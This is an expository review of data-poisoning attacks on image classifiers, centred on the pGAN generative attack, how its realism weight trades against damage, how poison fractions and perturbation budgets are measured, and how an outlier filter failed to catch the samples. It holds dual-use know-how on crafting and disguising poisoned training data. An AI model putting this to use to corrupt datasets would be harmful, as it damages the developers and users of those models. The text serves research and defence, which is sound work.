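# Poisoning training data with generative adversarial networks: attack strength against visible perturbation

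## Data poisoning and generative adversarial networks

In data poisoning, an attacker adds samples to a machine-learning model's training set, or alters samples already there, so that the trained model makes errors it would not otherwise make. Such attacks predate deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Two years later, other researchers filled spam messages with words from ordinary mail, and a filter trained on those messages marked more legitimate mail as spam.

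Models are vulnerable to data poisoning because developers gather data from sources they do not control. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, give the example of PDFRate, an online malware detector that accepted users' corrections of its verdicts, including false ones. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay among the real cases. Tay learned language from its users, some of whom taught it offensive statements. Such attacks need no mathematics, but since 2017 researchers have also trained neural networks to generate poisoning samples. Some of these networks are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes samples while another learns to tell them from genuine ones.

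### How planted samples change a classifier

A classifier assigns each input to one of several classes. Suppose there are two classes, stop signs and speed-limit signs. The developer collects and labels photographs of both. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, in small steps that reduce a loss. The loss is large when the model's predictions disagree with the labels. If each photograph is a point on a plane, training produces a line, called the decision boundary, with most stop signs on one side and most speed-limit signs on the other.

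The procedure doesn't check whether the labels are right. If someone adds points from the stop-sign side with the label "speed limit", the line that best fits all the points tilts, and some real stop signs fall on the wrong side.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, measured the effect of poisoning on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes, on 100 images. They then took a 7, labelled it 1, and changed its pixels step by step to raise the error on other images. Adding one such image to the training data raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The changes were visible, as the lower stroke of the 7 straightened and came to resemble a 1. According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014),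 which reports the same experiment, this result was the best of five restarts. Without restarts, the attacker had to control at least 4–6% of the training data to do as much harm.

### Kinds of poisoning

An availability attack makes a model useless by lowering its overall accuracy. The tilted line is an example. Much of the literature calls such attacks indiscriminate. Vassilev and colleagues note that ordinary accuracy monitoring usually reveals them once the model is running.

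A targeted attack causes chosen errors on particular inputs or classes. In the street-sign case the boundary stays almost where it was, except for a small dent around one particular stop sign, which the model now reads as a speed limit. The target can also be a whole class. Muñoz-González and colleagues set out in 2017 to have handwritten 8s read as 3s, and with poisoning samples making up less than 4% of the data they raised the error rate on 8s from about 20% to 50%, with only a slight side effect on 3s. (They themselves filed this under availability attacks, because a whole class became unreliable. The categories blur at the edges.)

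A backdoor attack makes a model err only when an input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes an early case in which a small yellow sticker made a classifier label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The attacker must both plant samples with the trigger in the training set and put the trigger on the input when the model is used.

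Poisoning attacks also differ in whether they change labels. In label flipping, the crudest attack, the attacker changes only the labels and leaves the images alone, so a person who looks through the data can catch a stop sign labelled "speed limit". In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the image, but it still looks like what its label says. This suits an attacker who can't control the labels, for instance where antivirus tools label whatever files people submit. Goldblum and colleagues listed "true clean-label attacks" among the field's open problems because existing clean-label methods often allowed changes large enough to corrupt the image visibly.

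### What the attacker knows and controls

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the training data, the model's architecture and how the victim trains it. This is rarely realistic, and researchers study it mainly to find the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing except perhaps the model's answers to queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between. An attacker who lacks the victim's model can train a substitute, called a surrogate classifier, and craft samples against it, hoping that they also harm the victim's model.

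How well poisoning samples transfer between models depends on the pair of models. In their 2017 tests on spam and malware data, Muñoz-González and colleagues found that samples crafted against one linear classifier did about as much harm to another. The same samples did less, but still noticeable, harm to a small neural network. Samples crafted against the neural network had much less impact on the linear models.

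Attackers differ in what they control as well as in what they know. The main measure of control is the poison fraction, the share of the training set that is poisoned. Some attackers can also choose labels, alter other people's samples as well as add new ones, or change inputs after deployment. Some victims outsource the whole training process to a company that could then tamper with any part of it. A crude availability attack would still fail in that setting, because the customer would test the model's accuracy on delivery and reject the model.

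Up to 2022, researchers studying clean-label availability attacks on deep networks assumed that the attacker could alter a large part of the training set. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* calls this "a very demanding setting" and leaves open whether such attacks could seriously damage deep networks in practice.

### The two-level problem

Finding the most harmful samples is an optimisation problem with another one inside it. Write S for the victim's clean training data, P for the poisoning samples and Φ for the collection of samples that the attacker may use, which is where any limit on their appearance enters (a perturbation budget, for example). Let T be a set of clean examples kept out of training, and L(X, w) the loss on a set X of a model with parameters w. The attacker's problem is

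max over P in Φ of L(T, ŵ)

subject to ŵ = arg min over w of L(S ∪ P, w).

The attacker picks samples that maximise the model's error on clean data, given that the victim trains in good faith to minimise the loss on the mixture. For a targeted attack, the first line changes to minimising the loss on the examples in T, which are given the wrong labels that the attacker wants the model to produce.

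The planted image affects the first line only through ŵ, so the attacker has to work out how the trained parameters would shift if a pixel changed. For simple models, whose loss has a single minimum, a formula gives this shift, but it requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter. With p parameters, the time grows as p³ and the memory as p². Even a small network with a million parameters would need a matrix of a trillion entries and about 10¹⁸ operations to invert it. The attacker would have to repeat this, and retrain the model, after every small adjustment to the planted image. The formula also assumes that training has settled exactly at a minimum, which seldom happens with deep networks.

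In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues found a way to avoid the matrix. They ran a limited number of training steps and then retraced them backwards to obtain the gradient, so the computation grows only with the number of steps. In an experiment with 1,000 training digits, this almost doubled the error of a linear classifier when poisoning samples made up less than 6% of the data. However, the method optimised one sample at a time, and the experiment used at most 60 poisoning samples.

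Computation time limits how many poisoning samples an attacker can produce. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) describes older gradient attacks as "extremely slow" even with simple classifiers and a set of 13,007 images of 1s and 7s. A poison fraction of 5% there means about 650 samples, and the experimenters could finish the comparison only by adding many copies of each optimised sample. Later shortcuts made targeted attacks on deep networks feasible. One of them, Witches' Brew, worked against networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It makes the poisoning samples push the network's parameters in the same direction as the attacker's goal would. Goldblum and colleagues still considered this method computationally intensive.

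### How a GAN works

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced GANs as a way to produce new samples that resemble a given set of data. The generator, G, takes a list of random numbers z and turns it into a sample G(z), such as an image. The discriminator, D, takes a sample and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the sample is genuine. Training goes round a loop:

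1. The generator turns a batch of random inputs into samples, and the training program draws a batch of genuine examples x.
2. An update to the discriminator raises D(x) on the genuine examples and lowers D(G(z)) on the generated ones.
3. An update to the generator, with the discriminator held fixed, raises D(G(z)).

Both updates act on a single quantity, which the discriminator's updates push up and the generator's push down:

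min over G, max over D of V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where E stands for the average over genuine examples in the first term and over random inputs in the second. An objective of this form, in which one side minimises what the other maximises, is a minimax objective.

For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator returns the density of genuine data at x divided by the sum of the genuine and generated densities. If an image is three times as likely to come from the real data as from the generator, it returns 0.75. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator does best when its distribution matches the real one exactly. The best discriminator then returns ½ for every sample, and V equals −log 4. The proof assumes an idealised case where training adjusts the distributions themselves. Real training adjusts the parameters of two networks, and *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*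 (2017) states that the convergence result does not carry over. One familiar failure is mode collapse, where the generator maps many random inputs to nearly the same output.

*Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) extended the design so that a user can ask for a particular class. Both networks receive the class label y along with their usual input. Given the label 7, for example, the generator has to produce a 7, and the discriminator estimates whether the image is a genuine 7. In the objective, D(x) becomes D(x | y) and G(z) becomes G(z | y). A poisoner needs this control because every planted sample enters the training set under some label.

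A GAN that perfectly reproduced the genuine data distribution would be useless for poisoning, because its samples, correctly labelled, would be more good training data. The generator needs a second aim, harming a classifier, to pull it away from that distribution. pGAN, the best-known design of this kind, adds this aim to the conditional GAN objective. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps, have since overtaken GANs in image synthesis generally.

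### Why train a generator

Generators are attractive for poisoning because, once trained, they make each new sample in one forward pass, with no inner optimization problem to solve. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017) measured the speedup in *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*. Their baseline estimated the effect of each pixel separately, by changing it slightly and measuring the change in loss, so the work grew with the size of the image. Their generator, an autoencoder (a network that compresses an input and rebuilds it), learned instead from the loss and gradients of the model under attack. It made poisoning samples up to 239 times faster than the baseline, but they did slightly less damage. GANs inspired the design, but the model under attack took the place of the usual discriminator, and the training did not reward samples for looking genuine.

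Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019) introduced pGAN in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*. They argued that attacks need to scale to large training sets, where poisoning even 1% of a million images takes 10,000 samples. They also objected that earlier attacks, when unconstrained, tended to produce outliers that a filter could remove, and that adding constraints increased the already heavy computation needed to solve the two-level problem. A discriminator provides a constraint that the generator can learn during training.

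Training a generator takes a lot of computation, and Goldblum and colleagues warned that its samples may be less effective than ones optimised directly. An attacker who needs only five samples therefore has little reason to train one. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that GANs can produce poisoning samples "indistinguishable from legitimate data". Supporting that claim requires measuring how well people and filters can detect the samples.

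Around 2020, several groups proposed using data poisoning to protect people whose pictures end up in training sets without their consent. Fawkes altered face photographs so that recognition systems would fail to match them to unaltered ones, though later work found it ineffective against real-world systems. LowKey, which used larger datasets and several surrogate models, did evade commercial systems. Goldblum and colleagues describe another proposal, secure dataset release, which alters every image in a dataset before publication so that a model trained on the images has poor accuracy. Feng and colleagues had pursued the same goal in 2019 with an autoencoder.

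Assuming that an intruder controls most of a training set is a strong assumption, but it is reasonable for a publisher protecting their own collection. The protection weakens if the person training the model mixes in clean data from elsewhere. Publishers also have their own reason to keep the changes small, since people still have to want to look at the pictures.

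## Measuring attack strength and the size of a perturbation

A publisher who alters pictures before releasing them wants small changes to cause a large loss of accuracy in models trained on them. To test whether this is possible, researchers have to measure both the change and the loss. They use several measures of each, and some results look comparable when they are not.

### Measures of attack strength

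Researchers usually measure the strength of an availability attack by how much it lowers clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) altered all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. ResNet-18, a common image network, reached 94.56% accuracy after training on the clean images and 6.25% after training on the altered ones. Random guessing would score 10%, but accuracy can fall below that because the changes teach the network to link features of one class with the label of another.

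The result also depends on when the experimenter measures accuracy. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, rebuilt this attack and followed the model through 100 passes over the training data. Accuracy peaked at 57.3% early in training and ended at 8.15%. A developer who checks progress on some clean images and keeps the best version of the model would end up near the peak, even without knowing about the attack. Using peak instead of final accuracy can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. A version of the attack with 100 optimisation steps per image instead of 250 left a final accuracy of 11.59%, so it looks slightly weaker. But its peak was only 45.02%, which makes it the stronger of the two against a victim who stops early.

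Overall accuracy can hide serious damage to one class. Muñoz-González and colleagues used pGAN to make a ten-digit classifier read 3s as 5s. At a poison fraction of 4%, the share of 3s misread as 5s rose from 1.1% to 13.1%. The overall error rose only slightly because, if all ten digits are about equally common, 12 more mistakes per hundred 3s add only 1.2 points. The poison fraction is misleading in the same way. With 10,000 training images, 4% is 400 samples, all labelled 5, alongside about 1,000 genuine 5s, so around 30% or 40% of that class was poisoned.

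For backdoor attacks and attacks on particular inputs, researchers report the attack success rate, the share of attacked test inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants. An attack on a single photograph either works or fails in a given training run, so researchers have to repeat the training to measure its success rate. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran 900 attacks on 100 photographs of planes, one per photograph for each of the nine wrong classes, and trained eight models per attack. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked all eight times and 17.44% worked less than 40% of the time.

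The measured success rate is also uncertain when there are few trials. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found that the papers introducing three well-known attacks had used between 10 and 50 trials per experiment. If an attack succeeds half the time, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / N), which is 16 percentage points for 10 trials and 5 for the 100 that they ran. In their benchmark, Witches' Brew succeeded in 26% of trials on CIFAR-10, while Xu and colleagues measured 78.94% for the same method at the same poison fraction, 1%. Part of the gap is presumably because Xu and colleagues assumed the attacker had full knowledge, while the benchmark averaged over three network architectures, only one of which the attacker had seen.

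### The baseline for lost accuracy

If an attacker adds samples to a clean training set, the poisoned model can be compared with one trained on the original set, because deleting the added samples restores it. If the attacker alters existing samples, each one is also a clean sample lost, so the same comparison also measures the effect of having less clean data. Fowl and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 with 80% of the images poisoned, and it reached 88.23% accuracy. A model trained on only the clean 20% reached 87.90%, so the poisoned images did no harm and may even have helped a little. A model trained on the fully clean set reached 94.56%, more than six points higher than the poisoned model, because it had five times as much clean data.

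The fair baseline is a model trained with the poisoned samples removed. A victim who detects the attack can delete the altered images but usually can't get the originals back, so that model is the best they can get.

Whether 88.23% counts as a success depends on the aim. Fowl and colleagues treat poisoning as effective if the altered images don't add significantly to accuracy, which suits a publisher who wants scraped pictures to be useless. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) similarly reports that adding the poisoned part to the clean part improves accuracy little. An attacker who wants to do harm has to push accuracy below the baseline. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, apply this stricter test to noise in which each value is calculated from its neighbours. With 5% of CIFAR-10 clean, training on the clean part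 alone gave 74.97% accuracy, and adding the poisoned 95% lowered this to 62.69%, although the four runs varied widely. With 40% clean, accuracy fell from 90.84% to 87.63%.

The same issue arises in the two-class tests of pGAN, where Muñoz-González and colleagues replaced genuine 5s with generated ones to keep the classes equal in size. At a poison fraction of 40%, this left about 100 genuine 5s against 500 genuine 3s, while the clean comparison model had 500 of each. But the missing 5s probably don't explain the damage, because a shortage of 5s should make a classifier misread 5s, and pGAN made it misread 3s.

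### Two limits called a budget

Papers on poisoning use "budget" for both the poison fraction and the perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed to a single sample. These limits are different because an attacker could change every image slightly or a few images drastically. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) let the attacker change at most n samples, each by at most ε, and set a separate limit on changes to the labels. Setting the label limit to zero gives a clean-label attack, and setting ε to zero gives label flipping. Experimenters can also vary one limit and hold the other fixed, as in *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024), where the poison fraction runs from 40% to 100% and the change per sample stays at 25/255.

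The meaning of ε differs from paper to paper. Xu and colleagues use it for the poison fraction. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) do the same in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* and write ε with a subscript σ for the change per sample. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lists both poison fractions and values of ε as "attack budgets", but its ε limits changes to the inputs of a trained model, not to the training data.

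The poison fraction can be measured relative to the clean samples or to the whole mixed training set. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) uses the ratio of poisoned to clean samples. If that ratio is r, the poisoned share of the mixed set is r/(1 + r). The two measures are nearly equal at 3%, but an attacker who adds one poisoned sample for each clean one has a ratio of 100% and a share of 50%. The percentage alone is also a poor basis for comparing attacks. When Schwarzschild and colleagues held it at 1% and varied the size of the training set, success rates changed with no consistent trend.

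An attacker who can choose every value in each poisoning sample may still fail if the poison fraction is too small. Lu and colleagues proved this in 2023 for logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at particular parameters w. Training settles where the average gradient of the loss is zero, so at w the gradients from the poisoning samples must cancel those from the clean data. Measured by the inner product of w with the gradient, one poisoning sample can offset at most about 0.28, however extreme its values. If the clean samples average c in the opposite direction, the attacker needs at least c/0.28 poisoning samples for every clean one, or five per hundred when c = 0.014. Least-squares regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, has no such limit, so any poison fraction above zero is enough in principle.

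### Measuring the change to an image

A 32×32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, for the red, green and blue at each of 1,024 pixels. Image files usually store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale this range to run from 0 to 1, so a change of 8/255 is eight steps of brightness. Write x for the base image, x′ for the poisoning sample and δ = x′ − x for the perturbation. Most papers measure the size of δ with one of two norms:

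‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²), where d is the number of values.

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, regardless of how many others change. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed data, so every change contributes to it.

Suppose an attacker changes all 3,072 values by 8/255. The ℓ2 distance is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. If the attacker instead turns one pixel from black to white, three values change by 1 and the ℓ2 distance is √3, or about 1.73. The ℓ2 distance is therefore almost the same for a faint haze over the whole picture as for a single white dot. The ℓ∞ distance is 8/255, or about 0.031, for the haze and 1 for the dot. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows only the haze, while an ℓ2 limit of 1.75 allows both.

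Fowl and colleagues describe an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 as standard practice for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An ℓ2 limit has to grow with the square root of the number of values in the image to allow the same change per value. For their autoregressive noise, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the ℓ2 limit to 1 for 32×32 images and to 3 for STL-10, whose 96×96 images contain nine times as many values. Both limits allow a change of about 4.6/255 per value if the noise is spread evenly.

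Some alterations don't fit this scheme. In their comparison of peak accuracies, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues included attacks that recolour or slightly warp a picture. Such changes can fall outside the ℓ∞ limit, so these attacks use other measures of distance. (How well any norm matches what people see is a separate matter.)

An unbounded perturbation can set each value to anything the data format allows, so the format still limits its size. For a 32×32 image, the largest possible change is from all black to all white, which gives an ℓ∞ distance of 1 and an ℓ2 distance of 55.4. Sosnin and colleagues similarly define arbitrary replacement as requiring the new sample to lie within a fixed range of inputs that doesn't depend on the sample it replaces.

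### Hard limits and penalties

An attacker who sets a hard limit keeps every perturbation within ε, usually by projection. After each optimisation step, the program moves the result to the nearest allowed point. For ℓ∞, this means clipping each value to within ε of the original. If a value starts at 0.5 and ε is 0.031, a step that takes it to 0.6 ends at 0.531. For ℓ2, the program shrinks the whole perturbation by a common factor. It also clips every value to between 0 and 1. Fowl and colleagues ran 250 such steps for their attack. The autoregressive noise needs no optimisation, so its designers scaled each pattern to the permitted length and clipped the image.

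The alternative is to add a penalty for large changes to the loss that the attacker minimises. Feature collision, a targeted attack from 2018, does this. It looks for an image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖₂² + β‖x − b‖₂²,

where t is the target image, b is the base image and f(x) is the list of features that a network extracts from x. The first term draws the poisoning sample towards the target in the network's features, and the second holds it near the base image in its pixels. The weight β sets the rate of exchange between them. A larger β discourages large changes, but no size is off limits, and a big change is worth making whenever it reduces the first term by enough. The same β can leave one picture almost untouched and ruin another.

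Schwarzschild and colleagues show a cat that feature collision made unrecognisable, although the attack's inventors had called it clean-label. A hard limit on the size of a perturbation does not guarantee that it will be difficult to see. Convex polytope, a rival attack, turned a photograph of a plane into an extremely noisy image despite an ℓ∞ limit of 25.5/255. Its inventors had compared it with feature collision, which has no such limit. The benchmark limits every attack to 8/255, and all of them did worse under that limit than in their original settings.

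### Samples without a base image

All these distances measure how far an altered image x′ is from its base image x. A sample that a generator makes from random numbers has no base image, so its perturbation is undefined. Zhao and colleagues therefore count GAN-made samples as fabricated data, separate from attacks that only alter inputs. An experimenter could instead measure the distance to the nearest genuine image, but genuine photographs of two different stop signs are also far apart in their pixels, so a large distance doesn't necessarily mean that anything is wrong.

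An attacker can limit the distance between the generated samples as a group and the genuine data. Lu and colleagues allow for this in their 2023 analysis by requiring the distribution of poisoning samples to stay within a set distance of the clean one. One suitable measure they give is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the samples of one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. Because this distance is an average, limiting it only loosely constrains any one sample. With a limit of 1.74 in ℓ2 terms, nine samples in ten could be exact copies of genuine images while the tenth lay 17.4 away.

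pGAN doesn't impose even this limit. Its realism weight, α, sets how much the generator gains by fooling the discriminator. Like β, α is a weight, so it guarantees no maximum. At α = 0 the discriminator has no influence, and only the output range of the generator's last layer restricts the samples. No formula converts α into ε. A result for pGAN at α = 0.1 and a result for an attack limited to 8/255 therefore can't be placed on one scale of visibility until someone compares the images themselves.

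## Generating whole samples that must look genuine

pGAN turns random numbers into complete samples, and only a discriminator keeps those samples from looking odd. Muñoz-González and colleagues trained three networks together: a generator, a discriminator and a surrogate classifier. Updates from the discriminator pull the generator's output towards genuine data, and updates from the classifier pull it towards samples with a high loss. The realism weight α sets the balance between them.

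The attacker first chooses a label for the poisoning samples. The main experiment used two classes, 3 and 5. The poisoning samples were labelled 5, and the attack made the classifier misclassify 3s as 5s.

### One objective for three networks

Write y for the chosen label. The discriminator's part of the objective is the same as in a conditional GAN:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x | y)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z | y)))].

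Here x is a genuine sample with the label y, so the discriminator compares generated 5s with real 5s and never sees a real 3. The classifier's part is

W(C, G) = −(λ E[L(G(z | y))] + (1 − λ) E[L(x)]),

where L is the classifier's loss on a single sample and x now comes from all the classes. The number λ is the share of poisoning samples in the data on which the surrogate trains. Inside the brackets is the ordinary training loss on a poisoned data set. The minus sign turns it into something to maximise, so that one formula covers all three networks:

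min over G, max over D and C of α V(D, G) + (1 − α) W(C, G).

The discriminator appears only in V and the classifier only in W, so neither affects the other's updates directly. The generator appears in both. At α = 1 the classifier no longer affects the generator, and pGAN becomes an ordinary conditional GAN.

Training repeats three steps:

1. The discriminator gets four updates, each on a new batch of generated samples and genuine samples with the label y.
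2. The classifier gets four updates, each on generated samples and genuine samples from every class, weighted by λ and 1 − λ.
3. The generator gets one update, with the other two networks held fixed.

pGAN inherits the usual troubles of GANs, including mode collapse, and Muñoz-González and colleagues used standard remedies such as dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. It also has a problem of its own. In an ordinary GAN, a discriminator that does no better than guessing suggests that the generator has finished learning. pGAN's samples should differ from genuine ones, so its discriminator stays above 50% accuracy and gives no such signal.

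That also means a detector with enough examples of the poisoning samples could identify others at better than chance. A defender seldom has labelled examples of an attack in progress, but can still train a discriminator to detect the poison. *Dirty and Clean-Label attack detection using GAN discriminators* (2025) applies this idea to both mislabelled and clean-label images.

### A stand-in for error on clean data

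In the two-level problem, the attacker maximises the loss on clean examples after the victim has finished training. pGAN's generator instead raises the surrogate's current loss on the poisoning samples. The term for genuine data in W doesn't contain the generator's output, so it doesn't affect the generator's update. Using the surrogate's current loss makes pGAN computationally practical because it avoids solving the two-level problem.

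The attack works well enough when the generated samples lie among genuine data. For example, a generated image might resemble a 3 but carry the label 5. A classifier that reads 3s correctly has a high loss on this image. Training reduces that loss by moving the decision boundary, so the classifier labels some images that resemble 3s as 5s, including real 3s close to the boundary.

But a sample can have a high loss and still do little harm. A large network could learn to label a strange pattern as a 5 without changing how it classifies ordinary digits. The discriminator may therefore make the samples more harmful as well as harder to spot, because it keeps them near genuine data, where a high loss is likely to mean errors on real images.

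### How α decides between two samples

For a single sample, the generator's loss is

α·log(1 − D) − (1 − α)·L,

where log is the natural logarithm and training makes the total as low as possible. Suppose the generator could produce either of two images. Sample A has D = 0.5 and L = 0.5, so the discriminator can't tell whether it is genuine and the classifier already gives its label a probability of about 61%. Sample B has D = 0.05 and L = 3. It looks wrong to the discriminator, but the classifier gives its label a probability of only 5%, so learning it would require a large correction. Their losses are

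A: α log 0.5 − 0.5(1 − α) = −0.5 − 0.19α

B: α log 0.95 − 3(1 − α) = −3 + 2.95α.

At α = 0.1 the totals are −0.52 for A and −2.71 for B, so training favours B. At α = 0.9 they are −0.67 and −0.35, so training favours A. The totals are equal at α ≈ 0.80. An apparently even weighting of α = 0.5 still favours B by a wide margin, because L has no upper limit, while A gains at most 0.69 from the discriminator.

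The crossover also depends on how the generator is trained. When D is close to 0, as it usually is early in training, log(1 − D) is almost flat and barely guides the generator. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore trained the generator to raise log D instead, a common fix for GANs. This changes the first term of the loss to −α·log D, which penalises B much more heavily for looking wrong, and lowers the crossover to about 0.52. A generator with α = 0.6 would then produce A, although the original formula favours B, so the same α can give different results in two implementations of pGAN.

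### The poison fraction during training

The poison fraction λ in the surrogate's training data need not equal the fraction that the attacker later plants in the victim's data. A low λ produces weak attacks, even if the attacker can plant only a few samples. The overall objective multiplies the generator's share of L by λ. The example above omits this factor, as does the generator's line in the published training algorithm. Including it with λ = 0.45 lowers the crossover between A and B from 0.80 to 0.64. With λ = 0.05 the crossover falls to 0.16, so a generator with α = 0.2 would already produce the realistic sample rather than the harmful one.

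Muñoz-González and colleagues varied λ in tests on 3s and 5s, with α = 0.2 and 20% of the victim's data poisoned. The values ranged from a tenth of the share of 5s to the full share, or about 0.05 to 0.5. Low values did little damage. The highest was effective, but slightly less so than nine tenths of the share, which they used in their main experiments.

### Two clouds of points

A two-dimensional demonstration shows where the poisoning samples fall as α changes. The experimenters drew 500 points from each of two slightly overlapping clouds, green and blue, and used logistic regression as the surrogate, so the decision boundary was a straight line. The poisoning samples were labeled green.

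At α = 1, the generated points matched the green cloud, as in an ordinary GAN. Lowering α to 0.8 and then to 0.2 moved them towards the overlap between the two clouds. At 0.2, most were still too close to genuine green points to count as outliers. At α = 0, they landed far from both the overlap and the green cloud. The generator was evidently not just blending the two classes, since a blend would have stayed between them.

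To measure the damage, the experimenters trained a new logistic regression on 40 genuine points and 8 poisoning samples, with no filter. The attack was very effective at α = 0 and had very little effect at other settings. In this demonstration, nearly all of the attack's strength came from samples that were easy to pick out on the plot.

The demonstration is weaker evidence about images than it seems, because its classifier was linear. A straight boundary runs across the whole plane, so a few distant points can tilt it everywhere, whereas a neural network can bend its boundary around those points and leave the rest unchanged. Muñoz-González and colleagues note that a non-linear classifier would have given a significantly different result, and they used non-linear classifiers in all their image experiments.

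### Digits and shoes

The image experiments used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. Each image has 28×28 greyscale pixels, or 784 values. The experiments used pairs of classes that resemble each other: 3 and 5 from the digits, and sneakers and ankle boots from the clothing. The poisoning samples were labelled "5" or "ankle boot".

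The researchers trained five generators at each of five values of α, from 0.1 to 0.9, and tested each generator ten times, so every average is taken over 50 runs. The victim's training set had 500 samples per class, and poisoning samples replaced up to 400 of the 5s or ankle boots. An outlier filter screened the whole set before the victim's network trained on what was left, so the error rates describe an attack on a defended model.

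The attack was strongest at α = 0.1, where it raised the error on the digits from 2.5% to over 12% at a poison fraction of 40%. Larger values of α had less effect. The error on the shoes was higher before poisoning, at 4.75%, but the attack raised it less. Muñoz-González and colleagues infer that vulnerability depends on the shape of the classification problem as well as on how well the classes separate.

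These effects are modest for so much poison. With 80% of the 5s replaced, the classifier still got almost 88% of the test images right. A single optimised image did more damage in the 2012 experiment on support vector machines, though that classifier had only 100 training images and no filter.

The attack on the ten-digit classifier used poison more efficiently because it concentrated on one error, misreading 3s as 5s. Its surrogate covered only those two digits, and α was 0.1, yet a poison fraction of 4% made the victim misread 13.1% of 3s as 5s.

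The effect shrinks as the training set grows. With α = 0.1 and 20% of the data poisoned, the gap between the clean and the poisoned classifier narrowed as the set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 images. The experimenters attribute this to the greater stability of training on more data. pGAN's main appeal is that it can easily generate enough samples to poison a large training set, but none of these experiments shows that doing so would cause much damage.

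### What the outlier filter caught

The filter came from earlier work, where it had been effective against optimised poisoning samples. It requires the defender to have some trusted samples from each class. To test an image labelled 5, the filter draws 20 trusted 5s, finds the five nearest in pixel distance and scores the image by its distance from them. The experimenters set the threshold to reject either 5% or 10% of genuine images.

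The filter's results show little sign of a trade-off between realism and attack strength, which should have led it to reject more samples as α fell. For every α of 0.1 or more, it rejected a smaller share of poisoning samples than of genuine digits, and 0.1 was the most damaging setting in the error experiment. Even at α = 0, where the discriminator had no influence, the rejection rate was "not very high".

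Muñoz-González and colleagues attribute the first result to the generator's conservative images, which are close to many genuine ones. Real handwriting also includes odd 5s that resemble few others, and the filter rejects many of these, but the generator rarely produces them. For α = 0, they suggest that a 3 is not far from a 5. The two digits share most of their strokes, so a 3 labeled 5 can lie within the normal range of distances between 5s.

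A filter that rejects genuine samples at a higher rate than poisoning samples makes the data worse. Suppose 400 of 1,000 samples are poisoning samples, and the filter rejects 5% of the genuine samples and 2% of the poisoning samples. It removes 30 genuine samples and 8 poisoning samples, so the poison fraction rises from 40% to 40.7%.

These results don't support the summary of the trade-off in the paper's introduction, that when an attack is too aggressive, "most poisoning points can be detected as outliers". This didn't happen on the digits at any value of α. Between 0.1 and 0.9, lowering α made the attack stronger without making this filter reject more poisoning samples than genuine ones. It is unclear what happens when the attack is unrestricted, because the error experiment didn't include α = 0.

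The choice of similar classes probably helped the attack. Sneakers and ankle boots share most of their outline, and a test on digits as dissimilar as 0 and 1 might have gone differently. The filter was also crude because it measured distance in raw pixels, so a sample could pass it and still look wrong to a person. Muñoz-González and colleagues judged appearance only by inspecting examples. At α = 0.3, some of the generated digits looked like 5s with traits of a 3, and others looked more like 3s. The generated shoes resembled high-top sneakers or low ankle boots, and some genuine pictures were just as hard to classify.

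### Generated samples against flipped labels

An attacker who can choose labels can make a classifier confuse 3s with 5s by relabelling real images, which is much easier than using a generator and keeps every picture genuine. Muñoz-González and colleagues expected plain label flipping to do more damage than pGAN when the victim has no defence, but also to be easier to detect. They therefore compared pGAN with a more cautious form of label flipping, which relabelled only the images of one digit that were closest to the average image of the other.

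With the filter in place and α = 0.1, pGAN raised the error more than label flipping did. It also gives an attacker more control, because it mostly made the classifier read 3s as 5s, while label flipping caused mistakes in both directions.

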